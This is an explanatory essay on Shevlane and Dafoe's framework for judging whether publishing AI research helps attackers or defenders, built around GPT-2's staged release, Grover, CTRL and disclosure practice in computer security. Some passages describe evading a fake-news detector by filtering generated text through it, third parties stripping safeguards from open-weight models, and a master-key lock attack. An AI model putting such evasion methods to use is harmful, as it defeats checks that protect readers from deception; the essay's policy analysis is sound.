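# Shevlane and Dafoe on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders

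## The GPT-2 dispute and the rules borrowed from computer security

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, ask whether publishing AI research that people could misuse leads to more misuse or less. A published text generator can help someone flood a website with fake reviews, but it can also help whoever has to keep them out. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They think this happens more often in AI than in computer security, from which AI researchers had borrowed heavily when they argued about openness.

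Shevlane and Dafoe define the security value of disclosure as the net effect of publishing on harm from misuse. This excludes the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and faster science. Publishing may therefore still be worthwhile when its security value is negative, if those benefits are larger.

### How security researchers disclose flaws

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's maker never intended, such as read other users' data. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the vulnerability as early as possible, so attackers and users learn of it at the same time. Under coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, the finder first tells the software's vendor, the company that makes it, and goes public after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch, a code change that removes the flaw. Supporters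 of the two practices disagree about whether the vendor should get this head start, but they mostly agree that the flaw should eventually become public.

One argument for publishing security flaws is that criminals and intelligence agencies are looking for them too and can find what others have found, so silence may protect nobody. Another is that defenders cannot repair or work around a flaw they don't know about. Security researchers also distrust "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, because the weakness is still there when the secret leaks.

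All of this is about software, where the story usually ends with a patch.

### From weapons to knowledge

The term "offense-defense balance" in the paper's title comes from international relations, where it means the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". Scholars there have studied how technologies such as the machine gun and cyber-weapons shift this balance.

Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to a piece of knowledge instead of a weapon. The offense-defense balance of knowledge is how much it helps attackers compared with defenders in their actual circumstances. For example, a written description of a software flaw shows an intruder where to get in and a programmer which lines to rewrite. If the programmer can fix the flaw in a week and most users then receive the fix, the description probably favors defense. The same description favors offense if nobody can fix the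 flaw.

Shevlane and Dafoe draw on earlier work about when openness helps security. The legal scholar Peter Swire compared open-source software with military affairs. He argued that public code helps defenders more than hackers, since flaws in software are hard to hide and news of a flaw prompts programmers to fix it. An army, he argued, gains little by publishing a map of its land mines, because outsiders can teach it little about them. Shevlane and Dafoe also cite Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel, who studied whether governments should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. Shapiro and Siegel found that the answer depended on how likely the terrorists were to have the information already, and on whether the government could use openness to find and fix new weaknesses.

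### The staged release of GPT-2

The dispute that prompted the paper began on 14 February 2019, when the San Francisco lab OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given a few lines, the model could continue them for a page or more, often coherently. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical values a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

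OpenAI withheld the large version of GPT-2, along with the dataset and the training code, and released a much smaller model as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It feared that people would use the large model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, but it hoped to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give the field some time to discuss the matter.

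OpenAI's motive was partly symbolic. Shevlane later interviewed OpenAI staff for his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. A senior member of the lab told him that OpenAI wanted to guard against misuse and also to break with the default of publishing everything, so that the field would start changing its habits before much more powerful systems arrived.

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it named the policy "staged release" and explained the reasoning. A lab publishes a family of models from smallest to largest, so that people can study the effects of each before the next one comes out. Meanwhile, other groups were building similar models and making their own decisions about release.

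| Date (2019) | Who | What became available |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 355 million parameters; larger versions for selected partners only |
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover: training code and smaller models; the largest for researchers on request |
| 20 August | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters |
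| 22 August | Two graduate students at Brown University | A replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters |
| September | The Grover team | The largest Grover model, for everyone |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later used the figures in the table for the same models.)

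When OpenAI released the 774-million version, it wrote that nobody had yet made a full-size model public, though it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The Brown students released theirs two days later. OpenAI released its own largest model on 5 November, a date that the technology news site Synced (2019) confirms. By then, the public had had a rough equivalent for about eleven weeks. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models were already out, but said it was finishing the sequence to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

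*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and colleagues at OpenAI, describes what the company learned about misuse in those nine months. Shevlane reads its tone as cautiously optimistic, since the feared machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms. In its note on the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as an aid to spam and phishing, but no code written for the purpose and no actual cases.

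OpenAI's partners had shown, however, that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on extremist material, and it produced propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

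The absence of known misuse is fairly weak evidence about the full model. For most of the nine months, outsiders had only the smaller versions, and readers are unlikely to report text as fake if they find it credible. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Borrowed arguments on both sides

OpenAI took the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where it has a definite meaning. In February, OpenAI had pointed to cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields with long debates about responsible publication. The term fit GPT-2 only loosely, because there was no vendor to warn and nobody was preparing a patch. The closest equivalent to a vendor was the handful of outside partners who received the larger versions early, and they used the time to study the model because it had no flaw for them to repair.

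Commentators picked up the same vocabulary at once. A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. "Zero-day" is the security term for a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has had any time to fix it. Howard reported a mostly negative reaction from academic language researchers, who thought GPT-2 was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of courting the press. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, defended the lab's decision because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never been so dependent on social media for the truth.

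The fullest case for release came from Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington and the lead author of Grover. His team had built Grover to write fake news, in order to learn what a propagandist could do with such a model and how to detect the results. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers argued that the danger was limited for the time being, because the output was not good enough and propagandists would need a lot of human labor to keep it on message. He also argued that withholding the model would achieve little, since training the largest Grover cost only about $35,000 and a serious adversary could afford something bigger. Finally, he argued that defenders needed the model itself, drawing on the computer security practice of threat modeling, in which researchers study the attacks an adversary might use. Grover was such a threat model, and with further training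 it also served as a detector of machine-written news.

Only the last of these arguments implies that publishing improves security. The other two, if they hold, show that it does little harm. Zellers was more flexible than his conclusion suggests. He gave the largest model to more than 30 research teams after checking each applicant, but complained that his group had made up the rules by itself. He wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage people from releasing attacks without accompanying defenses.

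Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, adopted the security argument after changing his mind about the risks. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first criticized OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. His own team then built CTRL, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues described in *CTRL* (2019). It lets users steer the text toward a chosen style or subject, and critics of OpenAI had cited the lack of such control as a reason GPT-2 would be of little use to bad actors. Socher still favored openness, but he now treated the models' risks as a reason for it. In *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, the post that accompanied the release, he wrote that "similar to information security research", researchers needed access to the tools to expose malicious uses and guard against them.

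The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, set out to show that delay was futile because many other people could reproduce GPT-2. With two colleagues, they reported in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that two master's students with no experience in language modeling could reproduce many of the model's results for about $50,000 of computing. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan also used the comparison with software security to criticize OpenAI, which was delaying for several months when security researchers often hold back a flaw for only about one.

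Their replication is good evidence that capable students with a sponsor could rebuild GPT-2 within months, but weaker evidence about attackers in general. Google supplied the computing for free, and Shevlane values what the whole project used at $500,000. Gokaslan said most of that was wasted, and thought a patient person could train one model for under $10,000. The students had also adapted their code from Grover, so an earlier decision to publish made their work easier.

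In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark of OpenAI discussed the possible misuses with him but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that works on the safety of superintelligent AI, then told Leahy that releasing this particular model would probably do little harm, but that the field needed a habit of caution before far more powerful systems existed. Leahy kept his model private, and it later turned out to be much less capable than the original. The argument that persuaded him was not based on the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities or on whether GPT-2 favored attackers or defenders.

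### When the paper appeared

Shevlane and Dafoe posted their paper on 27 December 2019, seven weeks after OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, and presented it at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York in February 2020. It came too late to affect the decisions on GPT-2, Grover or CTRL, but could have affected later ones. Shevlane and Dafoe also knew some of the people they wrote about. They thank Brundage and Clark, who both worked on the GPT-2 release, for comments, and OpenAI had thanked Dafoe for his comments on a draft of its February 2019 announcement. Brundage, Clark and Dafoe had all helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that raised the possibility of delaying some publications for security reasons.

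Despite that closeness, the paper lists OpenAI's borrowed phrase alongside those of the lab's critics rather than defending the lab. Shevlane and Dafoe do observe that ideas from computer security are easier to use in arguing for prompt and full publication, so the borrowing helped that side more. They accept that those ideas often make sense for software, where knowing about a flaw is most of what a programmer needs to fix it. But they thought the people quoting security maxims had not examined whether knowing how to build a text generator helps anyone stop its misuse to the same degree. Their framework is meant to help answer that question by listing the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

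## What decides whether a publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe list separate factors for attackers and defenders. They drew on earlier models from Swire's comparison of software with military affairs and Shapiro and Siegel's study of terrorism.

### Two earlier models

Peter Swire started from two slogans that contradict each other. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while a slogan from the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, told a mailing list about software flaws that both are often wrong. His model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes, treats help to attackers and help to defenders as separate quantities. Each can be low or high, which gives four cases:

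| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing is the right choice in the open-source case and the wrong one in the military case, and it makes little difference in the public domain case. The choice is hardest in the information sharing case, where publishing greatly helps both attackers and defenders. Much of the disputed AI research probably belongs in this last group.

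Swire also explained why secrecy protects a military base better than a computer. An early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but the next ones know to walk around it, and one of them may post its location online. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack. Hackers can probe a firewall or a mass-market program repeatedly with little effort, so they soon learn how to get around the defenses. Surveillance is an exception, because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there.

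Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, modeled a government and a terrorist group that both search for weak points in society, the government to protect them and the terrorists to attack one. Publishing general information, such as the average loads on power lines, speeds up both searches. If the government finds and fixes weak points much faster than the terrorists find them, the terrorists lose too much by waiting for a better target, so they attack early and hit valuable targets less often. If the terrorists are much faster, releasing any such information does harm. Shapiro and Siegel consider this highly unlikely, because a government that publishes can draw on analysts throughout society.

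Once the government knows about a weak point, publishing it makes an attack more likely but can also make the attack less likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists attack every weak point they know about, and that publication guarantees they know about this one but prompts repairs that cut an attack's chance of success from 50 to 30 percent. If there was already an 80 percent chance that they knew, publication lowers the risk of a successful attack from 40 to 30 percent. If there was only a 20 percent chance, it raises the risk from 10 to 30 percent. Shapiro and Siegel add that better protection at one site may send the terrorists to another, which the government may value more.

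They advise the government to release captured documents and other information about the terrorists' own organization whenever society can make better use of the material than the terrorists can.

### How much attackers gain

Publication gives attackers little help if they would have got the knowledge anyway, a condition Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers can discover the knowledge independently, as an intelligence agency with its own AI laboratory might if it built a text generator without reading anyone's paper. They can also get it from other attackers, as when one gang works out a trick and sells it to others.

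Outsiders can rarely see what attackers know or how well they share it. Swire thought supporters of open source implicitly assume that outsiders already know everything relevant about a system, much as some economists hold that share prices already reflect all information. Adam Shostack disagreed in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004). He thought the argument for disclosure required only that attackers already know enough, and pointed out that it is hard to tell how good the underground market in such information is. Swire replied that if attackers need only enough information, there is less reason for secrecy.

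Shapiro and Siegel's rough test is whether a casual observer could notice the weakness. Anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals within blocks of the US Capitol. But if airport swabs missed a certain class of explosives, terrorists would probably need substantial research to find that out, so publishing it would tell them much more.

The other main factor is absorption and application capacity, an actor's ability to understand published research and put it to use. Publication helps attackers more when they have more of this capacity. Shevlane and Dafoe divide it into three parts, two of which are receptiveness and sufficiency. Receptiveness is whether attackers will read and understand the research. A gang that doesn't read journals gains nothing from a technical paper until somebody turns it into a tutorial. Sufficiency is how much of what an attacker needs the publication provides.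 A finished program that runs on a laptop may be enough by itself, while a description of an expensive training run leaves the attacker with most of the work still to do.

Transferability is how easily someone can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, or the reverse. Spammers, for example, can learn what to avoid from the design of a spam filter. Shapiro and Siegel describe a study that could help both attackers and defenders. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public data on fingerprint readers to study the checks at US borders. They found that terrorists could exploit the system by reducing the quality of their own prints. They also found that border officers could counter this by taking prints from more fingers when the first ones were poor, which would help even if the terrorists knew exactly how the remedy worked.

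### How much defenders gain

Counterfactual possession matters for defenders too, because publishing helps them less if they would have had the knowledge anyway. Alaska's main telephone exchange is in Seattle, and according to Shapiro and Siegel, Seattle officials did not understand its importance until outside analysts pointed it out. Publication favors defense in a case like this. It helps defenders much less when a technology has one obvious misuse that everybody already expects.

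Publication is more likely to help defenders when they have absorption and application capacity, meaning the ability to understand the research and put it to use. A large platform's engineers can use a paper on fake reviews to build a filter, but the volunteers who run a small forum probably can't.

Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors that apply only to defenders. One is how many more people and organizations will work on a solution because of the disclosure. US power companies rarely kept spares for the custom-made transformers in their substations, although replacing one could take months. Shapiro and Siegel report that the companies began to take stockpiling seriously only after many articles had described the danger. Publicity can thus help defenders even when the people responsible already know the information, because it pressures them to spend money.

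The next factor is whether an effective solution exists, and this depends on several things:

- How deep the weakness goes. A programmer can correct a faulty rule in a spam filter, but email is useful partly because strangers can write to you.
- Whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether detection is enough. A bank that notices a fraudulent transfer before the money leaves can stop it. Noticing a week later helps only if it leads to an arrest or deters the next thief.
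- Whether the attack is so powerful that it overwhelms any defense. Shapiro and Siegel doubt that more openness would do much to protect aircraft from bombs on board, because weight limits restrict what engineers can add.

The easier the remedy, the more publication favors defense.

Finally, the case for publishing is weaker when a solution is hard to spread or people are slow to adopt it. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the site's code once, whereas a warning about a telephone scam has to reach each potential victim. People will usually accept a software update but may put off replacing their locks.

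Publication does more good or more damage when more harm is at stake, so the decision whether to publish a flaw in Facebook matters more than the same decision about a small website.

Researchers can also choose what to publish and whom to share it with. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing the options, which range from a basic insight to code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. Researchers might put extra work into defensive tools and publish those, or circulate some material only among scientists. Shapiro and Siegel are skeptical about selective sharing of general information, because whoever holds it must know which experts could use it. For example, the managers of the border fingerprint system had never considered that someone might game it in the way Wein and Baveja described, so they had never shared information with outsiders who had the right expertise. Selective sharing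 works better for a known weakness, because the owner of the target is an obvious person to tell.

### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the Goldilocks zone. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, was probably in it. According to Shapiro and Siegel, he reportedly worked out how to make the nerve agent VX only after finding the formula for a precursor in a chemistry magazine. A small group with no research ability, like the Weather Underground in the 1970s, would have been below the zone because it could not have used the formula.

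How much publication helps an actor is roughly the chance that the actor can use the published result minus the chance that it would have had a usable version anyway. With invented numbers, publication might raise a novice's chance from 0 to 5 percent, a competent programmer's from 5 to 60, and an expert's from 90 to 95. The novice and the expert each gain 5 percentage points, and the programmer gains 55.

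The zone changes with the kind of knowledge. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so the zone extends upward to include other highly skilled people. The "script kiddie" case is named after hackers' slang for someone who runs other people's programs without understanding them. It covers software flaws that are very easy to exploit with the right code, so the zone extends downward to include beginners.

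One release can contain several kinds of knowledge, each most useful to people with a different level of skill and resources. Suppose a text-generation project publishes its paper, its code and its weights (the parameters of the trained model). A state agency with its own researchers and computers can write the code and train a model once it understands the method, so it gains most from the insight in the paper, unless it had already had the same idea. A fraud gang with two decent programmers and money to rent computers wants a model for a language that the released one handles badly. Its programmers could not build the system from the paper, so it gains most from the code. An amateur with a home computer cannot build or train a model but can run a finished one, so they gain most from the weights.

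Withholding the weights would stop the amateur for a while, but the gang could train a model from the code and sell copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar route in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety. They note that ordinary users don't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because a more capable group can do it and put the altered model online for everyone.

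### Should a lab count what others will publish?

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude counterfactual publication from the assessment. This is the argument that a lab's decision hardly matters if it expects a rival to publish the same result soon. They also exclude the similar argument that a paper adds only a small step to the existing literature. They say researchers should instead ask themselves "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

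This is the most contestable step in the framework, and Shevlane and Dafoe say little to defend it. Presumably they have a collective action problem in mind. If five labs are close to the same result and each expects the others to publish, all five may publish even though each would have preferred that nobody did. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly want researchers to judge individual papers by the family of methods likely to follow. For instance, GPT-2's text was hard to steer, but CTRL soon made generated text easier to control.

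By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, focus on marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond existing technology, closed models or some other point of comparison. An analyst first names a threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. The analyst then assesses the evidence of added risk, the ease of building new defenses, and the uncertainties and assumptions. By this standard, a model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk. A model that lets non-experts make sexual images of a particular person adds a lot, even though Photoshop already existed. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show an increase in risk, but not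 that the studies were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues have the better case on material that is already public. Nobody can recall a published paper or a downloaded model, so no rule the field adopts now will keep either from attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe's exclusion makes more sense for publications that a rule could still prevent, such as the rival's paper next month.

The argument that a rival will publish anyway is also weaker than it sounds. The rival's paper would help both attackers and defenders, so expecting it reduces how much the lab's own decision affects either group. The prospect of a rival's paper is no reason to think that publication helps defenders more than attackers.

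Marginal risk is the right thing to consider for a single lab that cannot influence its rivals. If four others will publish within months regardless, holding back gains only a short delay, which is useful if defenders can prepare in that time. Conference organizers, regulators and groups of labs set rules that cover many releases at once, so the field-wide question suits them. It also suits a lab that others are likely to imitate, and at least one senior person at OpenAI saw the GPT-2 decision that way.

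A good rule may still fail if too few labs follow it. If four labs withhold a result and a fifth publishes it, attackers still get it, and the four have achieved little more than a delay. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that the field would need a legitimate and effective way of setting norms, but their list of factors doesn't include how many labs would comply. Kapoor and colleagues note a related limit of their own method, which can reveal where developers and platforms need to coordinate but cannot make them do so.

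Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how closely to examine a model before its developer releases the weights. A model more capable than the best closed models gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level gets standard tests, and one well below gets lighter checks. They add that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases, even when each looks acceptable. If every new model were 5 percent more useful to attackers than the one before, the tenth release would be about 63 percent more useful to them than the original model. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would never see an increase of more than 5 percent. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, which partly addresses the field-wide question.

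### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse. They leave out wider disruption from the spread of a technology, such as unemployment or military instability, and the wider benefits of openness, such as international cooperation between scientists and more civilian control over science.

In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the same reasoning could apply to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. They mention the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that a graduate student wrote and meant to be harmless. A researcher would again ask whether careless people could use the work and whether they would have obtained it anyway. But the remedy differs because the fault lies in the technology itself, and its makers can sometimes fix it before release. For example, a team whose text generator tends to produce racist or sexist text could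 delay publication until it has solved the problem.

A commenter on *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a forum post about the paper, worried that publishing frameworks like this one might be counterproductive if people ticked boxes to avoid blame instead of thinking afresh about a new threat. The reply was that this framework helps people organize their thoughts and is not a list of precise things to check. Even a crude checklist could be an improvement where people otherwise have little incentive to think about risk.

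The reply is right that nobody could reach a verdict just by going through these factors, since they have no scores or weights. That also means two people can apply them honestly and disagree, and someone who has already decided can probably find support in them. The worry about blame is realistic too. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 people who worked in US homeland security, and 40 percent said they gave a lot of weight to possible political backlash in deciding whether to share information. Fifty-three percent thought backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone then targeted it. Officials like these might use a checklist to justify secrecy, and AI researchers, who were used to publishing almost everything, might use the same checklist to justify continuing to do so.

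## Why disclosure rules for software may not suit AI research

This framework favors disclosing software vulnerabilities, mainly because somebody can usually fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Many programs then install it automatically over the internet, and a change to a website protects every visitor at once. They add that attackers would probably get the knowledge anyway, because flaws are in constant supply and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. They think this is a reasonable case for publishing, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

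In practice, patches spread less smoothly. RAND, an American research organization, studied the cost of maintaining cyber-weapons and found that minor software updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones but only every 178 days for industrial control systems. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, note that people and organizations also often put off installing patches for months or longer. During that time, a published description of the flaw helps attackers. It is therefore safer to publish a flaw in a website than one in a factory's control system.

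### How often two people find the same flaw

Herr and colleagues also tested the premise that others will find a flaw anyway. They collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in four widely used pieces of software and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
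| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low. Herr and colleagues could count only people who reported the flaws they found, and criminals have little reason to report theirs. The count also effectively stops once a patch is out, since nobody gains much by reporting a flaw that is already public. Some records are also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

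Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, got lower figures from a private research group's stock of more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The stock covered 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.8 percent of the flaws in the stock. Over 90 days the figure was below 1 percent, and over all 14 years it was 40 percent. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after the group first found the flaw.

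Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people report to vendors, while Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that skilled specialists had kept for use. Ablon and Bogart suggest that these specialists look for different flaws, and use different techniques, from the people who publish. Herr and colleagues still thought the gap striking, since their own rates after three months were 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android.

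In both studies, most flaws went a year without a recorded second discovery, so the premise is too strong for a single flaw over a short period, though it is more plausible over a decade. Rare rediscovery also makes secrecy more attractive. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell vendors about flaws its agencies know about. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to share them if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough. Ablon and Bogart say the small overlap in discoveries may mean software has so many flaws that an attacker can usually find another. Fixing one would then protect users only modestly.

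The case for disclosing software flaws thus depends more on the patch than on rediscovery. Both studies are also old, and rediscovery is probably more common now that many more people can search for flaws. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of AI agents with people in offensive cyber operations. By 2026, maintainers also had a backlog of unpatched flaws that AI had found.

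### Fields without a quick patch

Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with fields where a cheap and effective defense is hard to find, such as research on how to make a new virus. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. If researchers cannot turn the published work into a vaccine or treatment, publication loses one of the main ways it could protect people. But publishing may be the better choice if they can develop a treatment reasonably quickly.

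Drones have disrupted airports and struck oil facilities, and Shevlane and Dafoe saw no cheap, effective defense when they wrote in 2019. A drone can approach a site by many routes and attack it at many points, so guards cannot simply block its path.

Shevlane and Dafoe imagine that scientists had published the engineering details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities, but not much better at protecting their own. The design of a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, doesn't help anyone build a bunker. Civil defense planners need to know how large the explosions are and how fallout spreads, but they can learn that without knowing how to make a bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe concede that this comparison leaves out the ability of nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

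Their remaining example is a dispute over locks. In many offices and apartment buildings, each door has its own key and one master key opens them all. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs, published a way to work out the master key from a single ordinary key and its lock. The attacker files down blank keys and tries them, learning a little more about the master key each time. Blaze explained in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* that this takes fewer than ten blanks and typically fewer than fifty tries, which the attacker can spread over several visits. He knew of no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys.

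Locksmiths were furious. In a later thread, *I was recently reminded of this*, Blaze recalled that they were upset less by the flaw than by an outsider making it public. Some people replied that any good locksmith already knew the trick, and Blaze wrote that he had "re-discovered" it. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Len Sassaman (2003) described the prevailing view in physical security that customers are not the best judges of the threats they face. He added that the lock is very rarely an intruder's easiest way in.

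Blaze (2003), in *[IP] Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, defended publication in the same discussion. He argued that people had been rediscovering the attack for a century, while customers who had never heard of it kept buying vulnerable locks. Resistant designs existed, but they had died out because few buyers knew why they needed them.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the case to show how difficult a remedy can be to carry out, since someone has to change each lock by hand. But the case is less one-sided than they suggest. If burglars already knew the trick, publication mostly informed landlords and tenants. It probably helped some new attackers at first, and it could help defenders over the following decades as they replaced old locks. The framework accounts for the difficulty of spreading a solution, but it gives researchers no way to weigh harm this year against better locks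 in twenty years.

### Trusting a familiar voice

Shevlane and Dafoe's main argument about AI is that its misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. AI automates tasks that normally require human intelligence, so it can take a person's place wherever people deal with each other at a distance, such as by phone, by email or in online banking. The weakness being exploited may then be an ordinary and useful part of social life.

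Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is calling. Nobody can send out an update that stops people from trusting familiar voices, and most people wouldn't want one, because recognizing voices is useful. A single fraud shows that such an attack is possible, but not how common these attacks are or whether published research made them easier.

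*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) gives some evidence of a similar weakness in how people read. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues had Grover, their fake-news generator, rewrite articles from propaganda websites, then paid raters to score how trustworthy the originals and the rewrites seemed. Three raters scored each article, and there were 100 articles of each kind. The average score was 2.19 out of 3 for the human originals and 2.42 for Grover's versions. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the experiment measured the effect of style and did not test whether anyone believed the claims.

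Some researchers had proposed warning people that more of what they read would be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden and can lead people to distrust true information too. Security researchers often say that disclosure lets users decide for themselves, but that helps little when users have no good options.

People can sometimes change their social habits without much difficulty. A company can require its staff to call the chief executive back on a known number before sending money. It is harder to get every family to do the same when a supposed relative calls in trouble, so Shevlane and Dafoe's point applies more to the general public than to firms with a finance department.

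The company's rule also requires very little technical knowledge. Its staff need to know that criminals can fake a voice, but they don't need the program that does it. A public demonstration could therefore give most of the warning, while releasing the program would mainly help people who want to use it. The main exception is a defender who needs the program to build a detector.

### Grover as its own detector

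Detection was the Grover team's main reason for releasing the model. Zellers and colleagues trained detectors on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested them on 8,000 others, half of them machine-written. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The best detector that was not itself based on Grover got 73 percent right, and the largest Grover got 92 percent right on its own output. The results for Grover depended heavily on size:

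| Detector's parameters | Against a generator with 1.5 billion | Against 355 million | Against 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

Grover can probably detect its own writing because of how it selects words. At each step it ranks the possible next words by probability, and a setting excludes the least likely ones. Suppose the excluded words have a combined probability of 4 percent at each step. Even a person whose choices followed Grover's probabilities exactly would have only about a 1.7 percent chance (0.96 to the power of 100) of avoiding them for 100 words in a row. The complete absence of unlikely words is therefore a sign that a machine wrote the text, and a detector that ranks words the same way is best able to pick it up. Removing the limit doesn't help an attacker avoid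 detection, because the text then becomes less like human writing as it gets longer.

This supports releasing generators. Zellers and colleagues also tested a defender who had between 16 and 256 examples of an attacker's articles. With those alone, the detector did little better than chance. Adding articles from a related generator, a smaller Grover model, raised its accuracy to around 78 percent.

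However, the detector can help attackers too. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the Grover team found that when it ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those that passed, these were harder to detect. The detector could recover only after training on many of these articles. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

Zellers and colleagues wrote that selecting among outputs in this way "didn't work well" for very long texts. It may be more useful for product reviews and comments, because short passages give a detector less evidence. An attacker can also train a bigger model than the defender has. Zellers and colleagues called Grover an effective detector even against a much larger generator, but that is generous, since its accuracy was between 71 and 80 percent.

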